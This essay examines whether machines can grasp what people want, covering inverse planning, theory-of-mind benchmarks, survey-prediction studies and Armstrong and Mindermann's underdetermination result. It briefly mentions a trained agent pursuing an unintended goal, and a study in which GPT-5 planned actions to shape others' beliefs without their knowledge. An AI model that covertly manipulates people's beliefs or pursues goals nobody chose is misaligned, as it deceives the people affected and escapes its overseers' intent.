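One of Haugeland's examples is about a friend who kept a tame white rat that followed her around the campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. She very sheepishly let down her jeans and pulled the rat out, and the passers-by applauded. Some German words for "sheepish" suggest that the person is simple or stupid, and others that she is bashful. Haugeland argued that a translator can choose the right word only by seeing that the incident was embarrassing. He also argued that to understand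 embarrassment, a being must have a sense of itself that events can awkwardly compromise.

The first claim is hard to deny. The second is about what such understanding requires, and the story of the rat doesn't establish it. A translator who had never been embarrassed might still have learned from many other stories what people feel when they undress in public.

In a later interview, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (Haugeland and Pagondiotis), Haugeland made responsibility the defining feature of human intelligence. In ethical matters, a responsible person can weigh an instruction against a duty and decide which to follow. A machine might be unable to make that judgment and still know why the woman with the rat was blushing.

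### Purposes of one's own

Biologists have a more exact version of the argument. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, starts from the fact that living things are autopoietic, meaning they manufacture themselves. A cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only in a regulated fluid, and the cell regulates that fluid with membranes and pumps made of those same proteins and fats. So each part helps produce the others. A candle flame also keeps itself going, but it doesn't build the parts that channel it. According to Jaeger, the cell's first goal is to go on existing, and this goal comes from the cell's own organisation, whereas an algorithm gets its objective, data and computing environment from people.

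With one further step, this becomes an argument about understanding:

1. Only a system that makes and maintains itself has purposes of its own.
2. Computer programs do not make and maintain themselves.
3. So computer programs have no purposes of their own.
4. Only something with purposes of its own can understand what others want.
5. So computer programs cannot understand what people want.

Jaeger argues for the first three lines. He also denies that language models grasp meaning, but his main reason is that their symbols have no connection to the physical world.

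Ezequiel Di Paolo, a leading proponent of the enactive approach, which treats the mind as something a living body does, refined line 1 in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005). A system that only produces itself either continues or stops, so while it continues, no condition is worse for it than another. Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, the ability to detect that one is approaching the limits of survival and to change course in time. A bacterium that swims towards sugar before it starves has this ability, so sugar is good for the bacterium but not for the test tube. If he is right, a description of how the bacterium works is enough to show that it has a purpose. His account therefore contradicts the part of the gap argument's premise 2 that concerns purposes, though it may also imply that today's machines have none.

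Jaeger relies heavily on the fact that a program's goals come from outside. But farmers bred border collies to herd sheep, and the dogs themselves still want to herd. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines someone who wants to live to see the twenty-fifth century. She builds a robot to carry her capsule, find power and avoid danger while she is frozen. All the robot's goals derive from her wish to survive. But natural selection shaped our bodies to carry genes into the future, so if derived goals are not real, ours are not real either.

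*Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* proposes a rule for arguments about thinking: reject any criterion that, applied evenly, would show that people don't think. The same rule excludes "its goals came from outside" as a criterion for lacking goals, because it would show that people lack goals too. Jaeger can reply that the collie's goals are its own because it is alive, whatever the farmers wanted. That is consistent, but it makes the argument depend entirely on self-manufacture. It is also doubtful that a program always acts on someone's behalf, since training can produce aims that nobody chose, like that of the video-game character that ran past the coin to the end of the level.

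If self-manufacture is what counts, how much of it would a machine need? Around 1950 the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built small wheeled robots that returned to a hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. They acted before reaching their limits, as Di Paolo requires, but made none of their own parts. *Robot Metabolism* (2025), by Philippe Wyder and colleagues, describes robots that come closer to self-manufacture. They consist of magnetic bars that can crawl and link up, and they can grow by taking in loose bars or bars from other robots. One robot used an extra bar like a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster downhill.

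These robots still can't make a bar. Jaeger could fairly say that a cell makes its components and doesn't just collect them. But no animal makes everything it needs, and people have to get vitamin C from food. Suppose a future robot learned to make its bars from scrap metal while the software that chose its actions stayed the same. Line 1 implies that it might then acquire purposes of its own, even though it would pursue the same things in the same way as before. Jaeger accepts that a program can imitate self-production but thinks the imitation will always be incomplete, and he predicts that any artificial general intelligence will come out of a biological laboratory. But the scrap-metal robot would physically make its bars rather than simulate making them, so Jaeger would have to explain what it lacked.

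Living things with no interest in survival are a different problem for the argument. In a footnote, Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefits to offspring and relatives, and he treats suicide as a rare exception that takes great effort. But when a hunger striker refuses food to get a law changed, her body's self-maintenance works against her purpose, and the purpose is still as much her own as any could be. A defender can reply that she could have it only because she was a living body first. That may well be true of human beings, but it makes staying alive what made her purposes possible rather than their aim, and we need a further reason to think that nothing else could make purposes possible. Line 1 therefore explains a bacterium's behavior well but is a weak argument about everything else.

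### Does wanting need feeling?

"Giving a damn" might also mean feeling something. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagines creatures called Weather Watchers, who are rooted to the ground and can want things without acting. They feel pleased when the sun comes out and miserable when it doesn't, and Strawson thinks it obvious that they can want sunshine. Even if they can, that doesn't show that desire needs feeling. Declan Smithies and Jeremy Weiss argue that it does in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action* (2019). They say that when we desire something, we are disposed to feel attracted to the prospect of it, and this feeling is what gives us a reason to act. On such a view, an urge with no tendency to produce any feeling would not be a desire.

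The philosopher David Chalmers takes the other side in *Reality+* (2022). He imagines beings he calls Vulcans, after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*, who are conscious but never feel pleasure or pain. A Vulcan might still want to understand the universe and devote its life to doing so. The example suggests that a being could have desires without feeling pleasure or pain, but leaves open whether it could have them without being conscious. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini go further in *AI Wellbeing*, arguing that some programs built around language models plausibly have desires even if they are not conscious.

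Part of this dispute is about how to use the word "desire". Lewis's cold desires, such as a reluctant wish to hire the better candidate, show that a desire need not feel like much at the time. Strawson's side can answer that a person with a cold desire is at least capable of feeling, and would probably be disappointed if the wish failed. This answer is not available for machines that may never feel anything. If AlphaZero cannot feel, then on the feeling view it wants nothing, however hard it appears to try, and losing a game is no misfortune for it. That would matter a great deal to anyone asking whether we can wrong a machine. It would not change AlphaZero's next move, which the network and the search determine in either case, or settle what such a program could find out about somebody else.

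### From not caring to not knowing

Even if the critics are right that machines neither care nor feel, their argument still needs support for line 4, the claim that only something with purposes of its own can understand what others want. Dreyfus came close to asserting this when he wrote that people organise their world with their bodies to satisfy their bodily needs, and that there is no reason to suppose anyone could reach this world by other means. Having needs is not enough for understanding, since a bacterium has needs and knows nothing about Ana, but it is harder to test whether needs are necessary.

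People sometimes seem to understand desires they have never had. Ana's sister has never smoked, but she knows that Ana's craving for a cigarette is worst after dinner and that it will pass. This is only weak evidence that someone can understand a desire without having felt it, because she may be drawing on her own craving for chocolate. People who have never felt physical pain are a better test, because they lack the experience behind one of the strongest human desires, the desire for pain to stop.

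In *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger, Kenneth Prkachin and Jean-Claude Willer studied twelve people born unable to feel pain. These people judged how much pain a face showed about as well as a comparison group did, and their estimates of how much various injuries would hurt were close to normal. But when they watched clips of painful accidents in which they couldn't see or hear the victim react, they rated the pain lower than other people did, and their ratings varied more. Those who scored higher for empathy gave higher ratings, a pattern the researchers did not find in the comparison group.

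This counts against line 4 in its strict form, since people can learn much about pain from faces and conversation without having felt it. It also partly supports the critics, because the missing experience did matter when those clues were absent. All twelve people also had other desires and other unpleasant feelings to draw on. Every human being cares about something, so we can't learn from human cases alone how much a being that cares about nothing could know.

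A better test of line 4 is to ask what caring would contribute. Someone who shares a desire can often predict what another person will do by imagining herself in the same position. She also knows what the desire feels like, which a machine without feelings may never know. But imagining oneself in another's place can mislead, as when someone who loves surprise parties arranges one for a friend who hates them. And people who have never had Ana's craving can still learn much of what we want to know about it, such as when it comes and what she would give up to satisfy it. If a machine can learn these things from evidence, it can know something about what Ana wants, even if it doesn't know what the craving feels like.

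### Relevance after 1972

Dreyfus made predictions that we can now check. He sorted intelligent activities into four areas and called the last totally intractable for digital computers. That area included translating natural language, guessing riddles and recognising varied or distorted patterns, and he listed no programs suited to it. He put chess in the next hardest area and cited the failure to produce a champion program as one sign of trouble there. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

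Haugeland's examples can also be used to test language models. In "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", we know by common sense that "it" refers to the raincoat. In one of Aesop's fables, a snake kills a farmer's son and the farmer cuts off its tail. When the farmer later offers it sweets and friendship, the snake refuses, because neither of them will ever forget what the other did. The language models of 2025 and 2026 can say which thing was wet, explain why the snake won't make peace, and translate the story of the rat with a word such as *verlegen* ("embarrassed").

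Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro (2025) tested this kind of ability more systematically in *Large Language Models Are Proficient in Solving and Creating Emotional Intelligence Tests*. They gave six models five standard tests, with questions such as what a person in a described situation would feel or what would help. The models chose the right answer 81% of the time on average, compared with 56% for people in earlier studies. Real situations are much less clear-cut than short descriptions with a fixed list of answers, so the scores don't show that the models would do better than a good friend. But the scores would be very surprising if a machine had to feel emotions to know anything about them.

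Dreyfus's main target was a way of building programs that is no longer dominant. In a 1988 essay, he and his brother Stuart described its guiding idea as the hypothesis that manipulating symbols by formal rules is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. His doubts about writing down everything that might be relevant have held up well. Language models avoid this problem because they learn from text rather than from hand-written rules, and the needs of the people who wrote the text had already determined what was worth mentioning. A recipe writer, for example, mentions that the knife should be sharp but leaves out its resale value. So Dreyfus may have been right that relevance comes from human needs, but wrong that a machine must have those needs to learn what is relevant.

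The two brothers also thought that a network that learns from examples would generalise as we do only if it shared our needs and emotions and had a humanlike body. Language models are strong evidence against this. Dreyfus also rejected the idea that more of the same would eventually solve the problem, a point picked out in The New York Review of Books's review of his 1972 book. Language models count against this view too, because once the method had changed, researchers made a great deal of progress by using more text and larger networks.

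A defender can point to failures that look like a lack of concern. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in an office for about a month. It kept charging $3 for a soft drink beside a fridge where staff could take the same drink for free, even after a customer pointed this out. When someone offered it $100 for a pack of drinks that cost about $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. A shopkeeper with rent to pay would have seen at once why both facts mattered. But the shop did much better in a second trial later that year, after Anthropic brought in newer models and better tools for tracking the business, even though those models had no rent to pay either.

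The defender's best remaining claim is that a machine's sense of what matters is second-hand. People had to want things before there was any text to learn from, and when their concerns change, a model can pick up the change only from what someone tells it or from other evidence. A machine couldn't have learned about the balcony from any record before Ana tried it. Haugeland may also still be right that computers don't give a damn. But whether or not the machine in her hallway cares if she smokes, Ana can tell it what worked, and the next evening it can suggest that she phone her sister.

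## Inferring what another person wants

When Ana tells the machine in her hallway that she wants a cigarette, it learns a fact about her, much as it would if she told it her height. It has gone from one "is" to another, and has crossed no gap. This is the simplest reply to the gap argument when "grasping" a desire means knowing about it. (A later section asks whether calling something a desire is already to evaluate it.)

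An observer's record can include what another person wants. Anscombe's detective could correctly write "he is looking for butter" in his notebook without wanting butter himself.

### Two meanings of "value"

This reply is easy to miss because AI researchers often use the word "values" for the things people want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell tried to clear up the confusion in a passage of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*. In ordinary speech, values help us resolve moral dilemmas, but in economics and AI, a thing's value is roughly how desirable it is to somebody, and the thing can be anything "from pizza to paradise". Russell means the second sense, and he suggests talking about preferences instead. He wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer, and to treat those predictions as uncertain and incomplete.

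The silver has a high value, in the technical sense, for Hume's burglar, and a machine can record this without approving of burglary. Moral questions arise again when people want incompatible things and someone has to decide how much each preference counts. Stuart Russell accepts that such trade-offs are unavoidable, whoever makes them.

### Working backwards from actions

Often nobody tells the machine what Ana wants, so it has to infer this from what she does. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compares this problem to vision. Computer graphics turns a scene into an image, and vision works back from the image to the scene. Similarly, planning turns a goal into actions, and an observer can work back from the actions to the goal.

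The observer starts with a model of how people plan. The model lists the situations a person can be in, what she can do in each, where each action leads and what it costs her. It then gives a probability for each action, depending on her goal:

P(action | goal) ∝ e^(β × value of the action for that goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". An action has a higher value if it gets her to the goal at less cost. The number β measures how reliably she takes the better action: at zero she chooses at random, and at very high values she almost never makes a mistake. The observer then applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence:

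P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose Ana gets up from the sofa. Her cigarettes are to the left and her phone is to the right. The machine assigns equal probability to her wanting a cigarette and her wanting to phone her sister. Suppose also that β is 2 and that a step toward what she wants is worth one unit more to her than a step away from it. Then she steps toward it with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, and away from it with probability about 0.12.

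She steps to the left. The machine multiplies each starting probability by the probability of that step, which gives 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 for the cigarette and 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06 for the phone call. It then divides both results by their total so that they add up to one. When she steps to the left again, the machine repeats the calculation from the new probabilities.

| | She wants a cigarette | She wants to phone her sister |
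|---|---|---|
| Before she moves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one step to the left | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| After two steps to the left | 0.98 | 0.02 |

These numbers depend on many assumptions. One is that Ana has exactly one of two goals. If she is going to fetch her coat, which hangs above the drawer, the machine has given her actual goal a probability of zero, and no number of steps will raise it. Another assumption is that the two goals are equally likely at the start. If the machine had started with a probability of only 0.1 for the cigarette, one step would have raised it to 0.45 and two steps to 0.86.

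The figure of 0.88 assumes that Ana wants to reach her goal without wasted effort, that each wrong step carries a penalty of one unit, and that β is 2. If β were 0.5, she would wander more, and two steps to the left would raise the probability of the cigarette only to 0.73. The calculation also assumes that Ana knows where everything is. If she wrongly believes she left her phone in the drawer, she will walk left to call her sister. Counting the second step as separate evidence requires assuming that her goal hasn't changed and that each step depends only on her goal and where she is, not on a habit of continuing in the same direction. Finally, the machine needs an accurate layout of the flat and correct observations of her steps.

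Any of these assumptions may be false, but none of them is that Ana ought to smoke or that smoking would be good. The machine uses even her rationality only to predict that she will usually take the shorter way. (The next section explains why behaviour alone can't separate a strange desire from an irrational way of pursuing an ordinary one.)

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this. In one experiment, 16 people watched dots move through simple mazes and rated how likely each dot was to be heading for each of three marked places. A version of the model in which a dot occasionally changes its goal correlated 0.97 with their ratings, compared with 0.82 for a version with a single fixed goal. A crude rule, that a dot wants whatever it last moved towards, scored 0.96. But when a dot went around a wall even though a gap in the wall offered a shorter way to one of the places,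 people inferred that the dot probably wasn't heading there. The rule didn't predict this because it didn't use the earlier part of the path.

The dots had no goals of their own, so the experiment measured agreement with human guesses. It shows that a computer can reproduce one way people work out each other's goals, at least in a maze where the possible goals are marked. In ordinary life, someone has to list the possible goals. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model to suggest what a person might prefer and how they would then act. The method uses these suggestions to infer someone's restaurant preferences from where they walk.

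### Desires nobody has acted on

Most of what we want never shows in what we do. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, says that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had occasion to run away from one. He calls the task of predicting such desires from the few that people display the value generalization problem. (By "values" he means psychological facts, and he invites readers to say "desires" or "preferences" instead.)

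Statistics can solve part of the problem. Spotify recommends bands its users have never heard, based on what people with similar tastes listen to. But this method needs precedents, and a new technology or a new kind of catastrophe has none. De Font-Reaulx proposes inferring values from other values. For example, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin presumably wants to stay healthy and a scorpion would threaten that.

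His formula says that the value of an outcome to someone is what it is worth to her for its own sake, plus the difference she expects it to make to other things she cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here r(o) is the value of the outcome o for its own sake, and each x is something else that o may affect. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine; the numbers here are invented. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0. She thinks her chance of catching it is 20% without the vaccine and 5% with it. Her expected loss is then 20 without the vaccine and 5 with it, so the vaccine's impact is 15. If she dislikes needles enough to make r equal to −3, the total is 12, and she gets the vaccine. If she believes she is already immune, the impact is 0 and the total is −3, so she doesn't get it.

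De Font-Reaulx thinks that researchers have overlooked such inferences because they usually represent a person's values as a list of scores. A list can show that Miriam values being vaccinated and not having the flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. A program given a record of her visit to the clinic might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then have no basis for predicting that she would want to sit away from someone who is coughing.

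The proposal also bears on Dreyfus's claim that we don't know what we need until we find it. De Font-Reaulx counts something as valuable to a person if she *would* judge it so on encountering it, even if she has never thought about it. By that definition, there was already a fact about how much Ana would like ten minutes on the balcony, on the phone with her sister. No record of her evenings included such a call, but a machine that knew she missed company and fresh air might have predicted that she would like one.

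But the formula can't supply the values it starts from. Ana's health matters to her and she knows that smoking damages it, so the impact of a cigarette is negative, yet she wants one anyway. We can make the formula agree by giving the cigarette a large value for its own sake, but we would have to learn that value from Ana. Working backwards is also uncertain, since Miriam may have gone to the clinic only because her employer insisted. So the method seems most reliable for desires that follow from ones nearly everybody has, such as the desire to avoid scorpions. De Font-Reaulx also asks whether a machine should help someone smoke if he wants to only because he falsely believes it is harmless, but leaves the question open.

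### Stories about what people want

Language models don't need to be given a formula for desires or a list of possible goals. Researchers test them with short stories like those psychologists use to study theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. Most of these tests are about beliefs. According to *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity* (2026), a widely used classification of such tests covers preferences only in narrow forms, such as recognising that someone else wants something different.

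In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 8,513 multiple-choice questions of 46 types, in Chinese and English. Most scores on the questions about desire fell between 80% and 95%. The models averaged about 95% on stories in which people have several desires, but only about 60% on the "yummy-yucky" task. In the original 1997 version of this task, an adult shows a child that she loves broccoli and hates crackers, then holds out her hand for food. Children of 18 months tend to give her the broccoli even if they prefer crackers.

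Failing a written version of a task that toddlers pass is a bad sign, but the average includes small models from 2023, one of which got only 5% right. The study's only human figure is how often two trained annotators chose the same answer. The researchers also used GPT-5.1, one of the models they tested, to expand most of the tasks.

Small changes in wording have also caused models to fail. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman took a story that a version of GPT-3 could handle, about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and made the bag transparent. The model still answered that a person looking at the bag would believe it was full of chocolate. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories on the same principles, since newer models might have seen Ullman's in training. They found that models trained to work through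 a problem before answering cope consistently better with such changes. They think these models find the right answer more reliably, rather than reason about minds in a new way.

A model's accuracy can also depend on the language of the story. In *XToM* (2025), the older model GPT-4o answered 85% of the simpler belief questions correctly in German but only 70% in Chinese. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites research in which models changed their answers to survey questions when these were reworded in ways that make no difference to people.

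A good score on stories may also be weak evidence of what a model can do with its knowledge. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to plan actions that would lead others to hold certain beliefs, without talking them into it. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks, more than the human participants did, though its success depended more on the context than theirs. Its mistakes on ordinary questions about beliefs didn't predict which of these tasks it would fail.

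### Predicting real people

In a story, the author decides what the characters want. Real people's wants are harder to infer, partly because people aren't always consistent. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults. Each spent about two hours telling an automated interviewer about their life and views, then answered a long social survey. In the revised version of the study, the model Claude Opus 5.5 had to predict each person's survey answers. The researchers removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview, and asked everyone the survey questions again two weeks later.

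| Source of the prediction | Answers that matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The commonest answer to each question | 59.3% |
| The model, given the person's age, gender and similar facts | 60.4% |
| The model, given the interview | 69.4% |
| The model, given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

With only basic facts about a person, the model did hardly better than giving the most common answer every time. With the interview and the person's other answers, it closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and how consistently people answer. But the same information didn't help it predict what people did in games with real money, such as how much they shared with a stranger. Its predictions in those games were no better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice, and they were too close to the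 choices that earn the most money.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, are more sceptical. They re-examined predictions from four datasets and found that in every one, the average of other people's answers predicted a person's answer better than the model did. A model can look accurate by predicting what people in general say. To test whether it captures anything about a particular person, they subtracted the average and looked at what remained, such as an unusual liking for jazz or dislike of cilantro.

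In one of the four sets, 2,057 people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. This let the researchers separate lasting differences between people from temporary ones. Most of the lasting differences were in how people answered particular questions, rather than in a general tendency to give high or low answers. The model captured about a tenth of these question-specific differences, while people's own earlier answers captured 58%. It captured nearly a quarter of them on questions about which policies people supported, but less than 1% on most of the others.

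In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), none of the four models predicted individuals' answers to an American survey better than a simple lookup based on demographic facts. On an international survey of values, all four did worse than the lookup, by 14 to 22 percentage points. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Responses?* (2025), older models matched people's stated choices about home heating only 30% to 50% of the time.

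Park and colleagues' better results probably came more from the interviews than from the newer model, because the same model did poorly without the interviews. Ahn and colleagues also suggest that a description helps only with questions related to what it contains. But missing information may not be the whole explanation. A simple statistical method that learned from other people's answers to each question gained two to three times as much from the same descriptions as the language models did.

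Much of this evidence is about attitudes, which are only partly about what people want, but it suggests that a language model is roughly like a well-read stranger who knows what people usually want but has to get to know Ana. That is a serious limitation for a machine meant to look after her. The gap argument describes a different limitation, since the extra facts that improved the predictions were also descriptions.

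### Understanding or surface regularity?

Some researchers doubt that correct answers show that a model understands what people want. Tong and colleagues suggest that models have a "simulated" theory of mind, which they learn from patterns in huge amounts of text, whereas children learn theirs by perceiving and acting in the world. Their main evidence is that many models do well on questions about hidden emotions, which children understand late, but badly on questions about simple preferences, which children understand early.

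Part of the disagreement is about what would count as understanding. *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity* describes a 2025 survey's division between behavioural and representational accounts. On a behavioural account, a model that reliably acts as if it knows what people want does know it. De Haan and colleagues take this view, and point out that it still leaves room for Ullman's criticism, because wrong answers reveal a shallow method. A representational account requires something inside the model that stands for the other person's state of mind, which test scores alone can't show. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) claims to have evidence that reasoning about minds and working out what speakers mean are functionally integrated in language models, which would be surprising if each relied on a separate set of shortcuts.

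The distinction between understanding and relying on regularities is also less sharp than it sounds. One of Park and colleagues' participants might say they are a full-time student but not whether they have a supervisor at work. The model can infer that they probably don't, because full-time students are unlikely to have jobs. That inference relies on a regularity, but so would a person's. In Ullman's transparent-bag test, the model relied on a regularity about how such stories usually go when it needed one about what people can see. It is therefore more useful to ask how far a model's knowledge carries over to new cases. So far, it carries over much further than in 2023, but unevenly.

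The pattern of mistakes doesn't fit the gap argument well. Tong and colleagues found that models did worst on questions about what another person can see from where they are standing, even though these are questions of fact. The median score was about 20%, when guessing among the four options would give 25%. If the is/ought gap were the obstacle, we would expect nearly the opposite pattern, with models doing well on matters of fact and badly on desires. The questions may not be equally hard, so the scores don't prove that desires are easier for machines than perceptions.

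## What behaviour leaves open about desire

In the last section's example, the machine concluded from Ana's two steps to the left that she wanted a cigarette, because it set β at 2, which means that she usually steps towards what she wants. With β at −2, she would usually step away from what she wants, and the same two steps would give a probability of 0.98 that she wanted to phone her sister. We are sure that Ana isn't like that, but we can't have learned this from her walk to the drawer, because both values of β fit it equally well.

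Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is completely general. They also connected it to Hume, which makes their result the gap argument's best mathematical support.

### A planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what she wants. The planner, p, is the process that turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes all her intelligence, habits and biases. Together they produce her policy, π, which settles what she would do in every situation:

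p(R) = π

An observer sees only what Ana does and has to work out R. To give the observer every advantage, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it already knows the whole of π, including what Ana would do in situations she will never meet. Watching her for longer would therefore teach it nothing. The observer is like someone who knows that two numbers multiply to 12 and has to find the first. It could be 3, 4 or any other number except zero, because there is always a second number that makes the product 12.

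Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p turns R into π. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π, so p(R) = π whatever R is.

So Ana's behaviour can't refute the claim that she wants only to collect stamps. Someone who makes that claim can reply that her planner makes her go to the drawer after dinner regardless of her desire for stamps. Her behaviour hardly narrows down the planner either, since any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function.

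Researchers already knew of milder versions of this problem. Doubling every number in a reward function, for instance, doesn't change which action is best, so we can't infer the scale from behaviour. This is harmless because the doubled function ranks everything in the same order. Watching a person in many different surroundings can remove much of the remaining doubt if she always acts optimally, but not if she may be irrational, because a strange enough planner fits what she does in all of them.

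### Three absurd accounts of Ana

Suppose Ana makes only two choices in her life. After dinner, she smokes a cigarette instead of phoning her sister. In the morning, she makes tea instead of smoking. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three ways to build a planner and a reward function that together fit any policy, and we can apply them to Ana's.

| | Greedy planner | Anti-greedy planner | Indifferent planner |
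|---|---|---|---|
| Evening: reaches for a cigarette | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Evening: phones her sister | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Morning: makes tea | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Morning: reaches for a cigarette | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A greedy planner picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward. If we give a reward of 1 to whatever Ana does and 0 to everything else, the planner picks what she does. On this account she is perfectly rational and always gets what she wants, even when she cries about it afterwards.

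The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest reward. If we reverse the sign of every reward, this planner also has Ana smoking in the evening and making tea in the morning, but the reversed rewards now imply that she hates everything she chooses to do.

The indifferent planner simply carries out her policy. The rewards are all zero, so she wants nothing and acts like a sleepwalker.

Any sensible account of Ana also has an absurd counterpart that predicts the same behaviour. Perhaps she wants above all to stop smoking but plans badly when she is tired. We can reverse the signs in her reward function and have the planner treat every reward function as if its signs were reversed, so that the two changes cancel out. In the resulting account, Ana wants above all to go on smoking, tries to do the opposite of what she wants, and fails at that when she is tired.

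### What a wrong guess could cost

A policy's regret is how much less value it achieves than the best policy would have. Suppose the machine must either give Ana the packet or keep it from her, and each outcome is worth between −1 and 1 to her. If getting the packet is worth 1 and not getting it is worth −1, then keeping it from her has a regret of 2, the largest possible here. If the values are reversed, giving it to her has a regret of 2. A machine that can't tell which case it is in can decide by tossing a fair coin, which makes its average regret 1 in either case. Any other odds would raise the average above 1 in one of the cases.

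The general result, which Armstrong and Mindermann take from a 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals, has the same form. Whatever policy π the machine follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R))

There is always some reward function for which the machine does at least half as badly as possible. This worst-case limit applies when the observer assumes nothing about the planner, and it doesn't tell us how likely the worst case is. A referee, whose comments appear in NeurIPS's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), thought that this part added little to the earlier paper and that the new and important part was about simplicity.

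### Does simplicity help?

Scientists constantly face many hypotheses that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. This preference, called Occam's razor, is the standard way around results like the one about stamps. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a complete description of something.

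Suppose, using invented lengths, that the shortest program that reproduces everything Ana would do has 1,000,000 characters. A planner and reward function that fit her behaviour can't together be much shorter than that, because adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function would give a program that reproduces her behaviour. The greedy pair can come very close to this minimum, at perhaps 1,000,100 characters. It needs the original program, a line that gives a reward of 1 to whatever action the program takes, and a line that picks the action with the highest reward.

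A sensible account must also specify which of Ana's actions are mistakes and how bad each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account has to give the size of this bias for each purchase and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If all this takes another 10,000 characters, then by Occam's razor we should choose the absurd greedy account.

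Armstrong and Mindermann call that last step a conjecture. The referee at first found it a strong assumption without enough support, though their reply to the reviews seemed convincing. One objection is that it confuses two comparisons. A sensible account of Ana is surely complicated, but so is her behaviour, and the shortest program for her behaviour may work by representing her aims and calculating how to reach them. In that case the million characters already contain the sensible account, and the greedy account is the same program with extra lines, which the razor rules out.

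Another objection is that the argument would prove too much. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions. Someone could propose instead that the universe started empty and has a single law, which lists everything that ever happens. By the same reasoning, this theory should be about as short as the shortest real physics, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

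A defender can reply that a machine has more to do than predict behaviour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that follows up the paper, describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. The angel theory would work just as well for prediction as Einstein's. But two accounts of Ana that predict the same behaviour may lead a machine to do opposite things for her. And if a sensible account has to identify her mistakes as well as predict her actions, it will be longer than a program that only predicts, unless there is a short way to calculate the mistakes from the behaviour, which nobody has found.

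It is not known whether the sensible account is the shortest. Even if it is, the reversed account is longer by only a couple of minus signs. On the usual rule, each extra binary digit halves a hypothesis's probability, so ten extra digits would make the reversed account about a thousand times less likely. That would be enough to favour the sensible account, but the number of extra digits depends on the programming language. In a language whose basic instruction is to minimise rather than maximise, the sensible account may be the one that needs the extra minus signs.

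Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a more extreme version of this problem, in which somebody could design a language that shortens the sensible account of Ana to the single character "0" and makes every other account enormously long. Their theorems therefore apply only to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. That restriction seems fair, since whoever designed the language with the "0" would already have to know what Ana wants. They also considered measures that count a program's running time, and found that the indifferent account still does well.

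### Is this Hume's law?

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of the is/ought problem. In their version of Hume's point, "what is" stands for a person's behaviour and "what ought to be" stands for her reward function.

But Ana's reward function represents what she wants, and "Ana wants a cigarette" is a claim about her psychology. Others use "ought" in the same loose way. The Future of Life Institute's *Inferring Human Values* summarises a grant to the Oxford researcher Owain Evans for a project subtitled *Learning "Ought", not "Is"*. The project aimed to infer people's preferences from choices distorted by procrastination and impulse, and to compare the results with people's own judgements about their preferences. Neither task requires deciding whether the preferences are good.

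The result is better described as underdetermination, which also occurs where no "ought" is involved. A two-metre shadow could come from a two-metre pole when the sun is halfway up the sky, or from a one-metre pole when the sun is lower. The shadow's length alone doesn't determine the pole's height, even though both are matters of fact.

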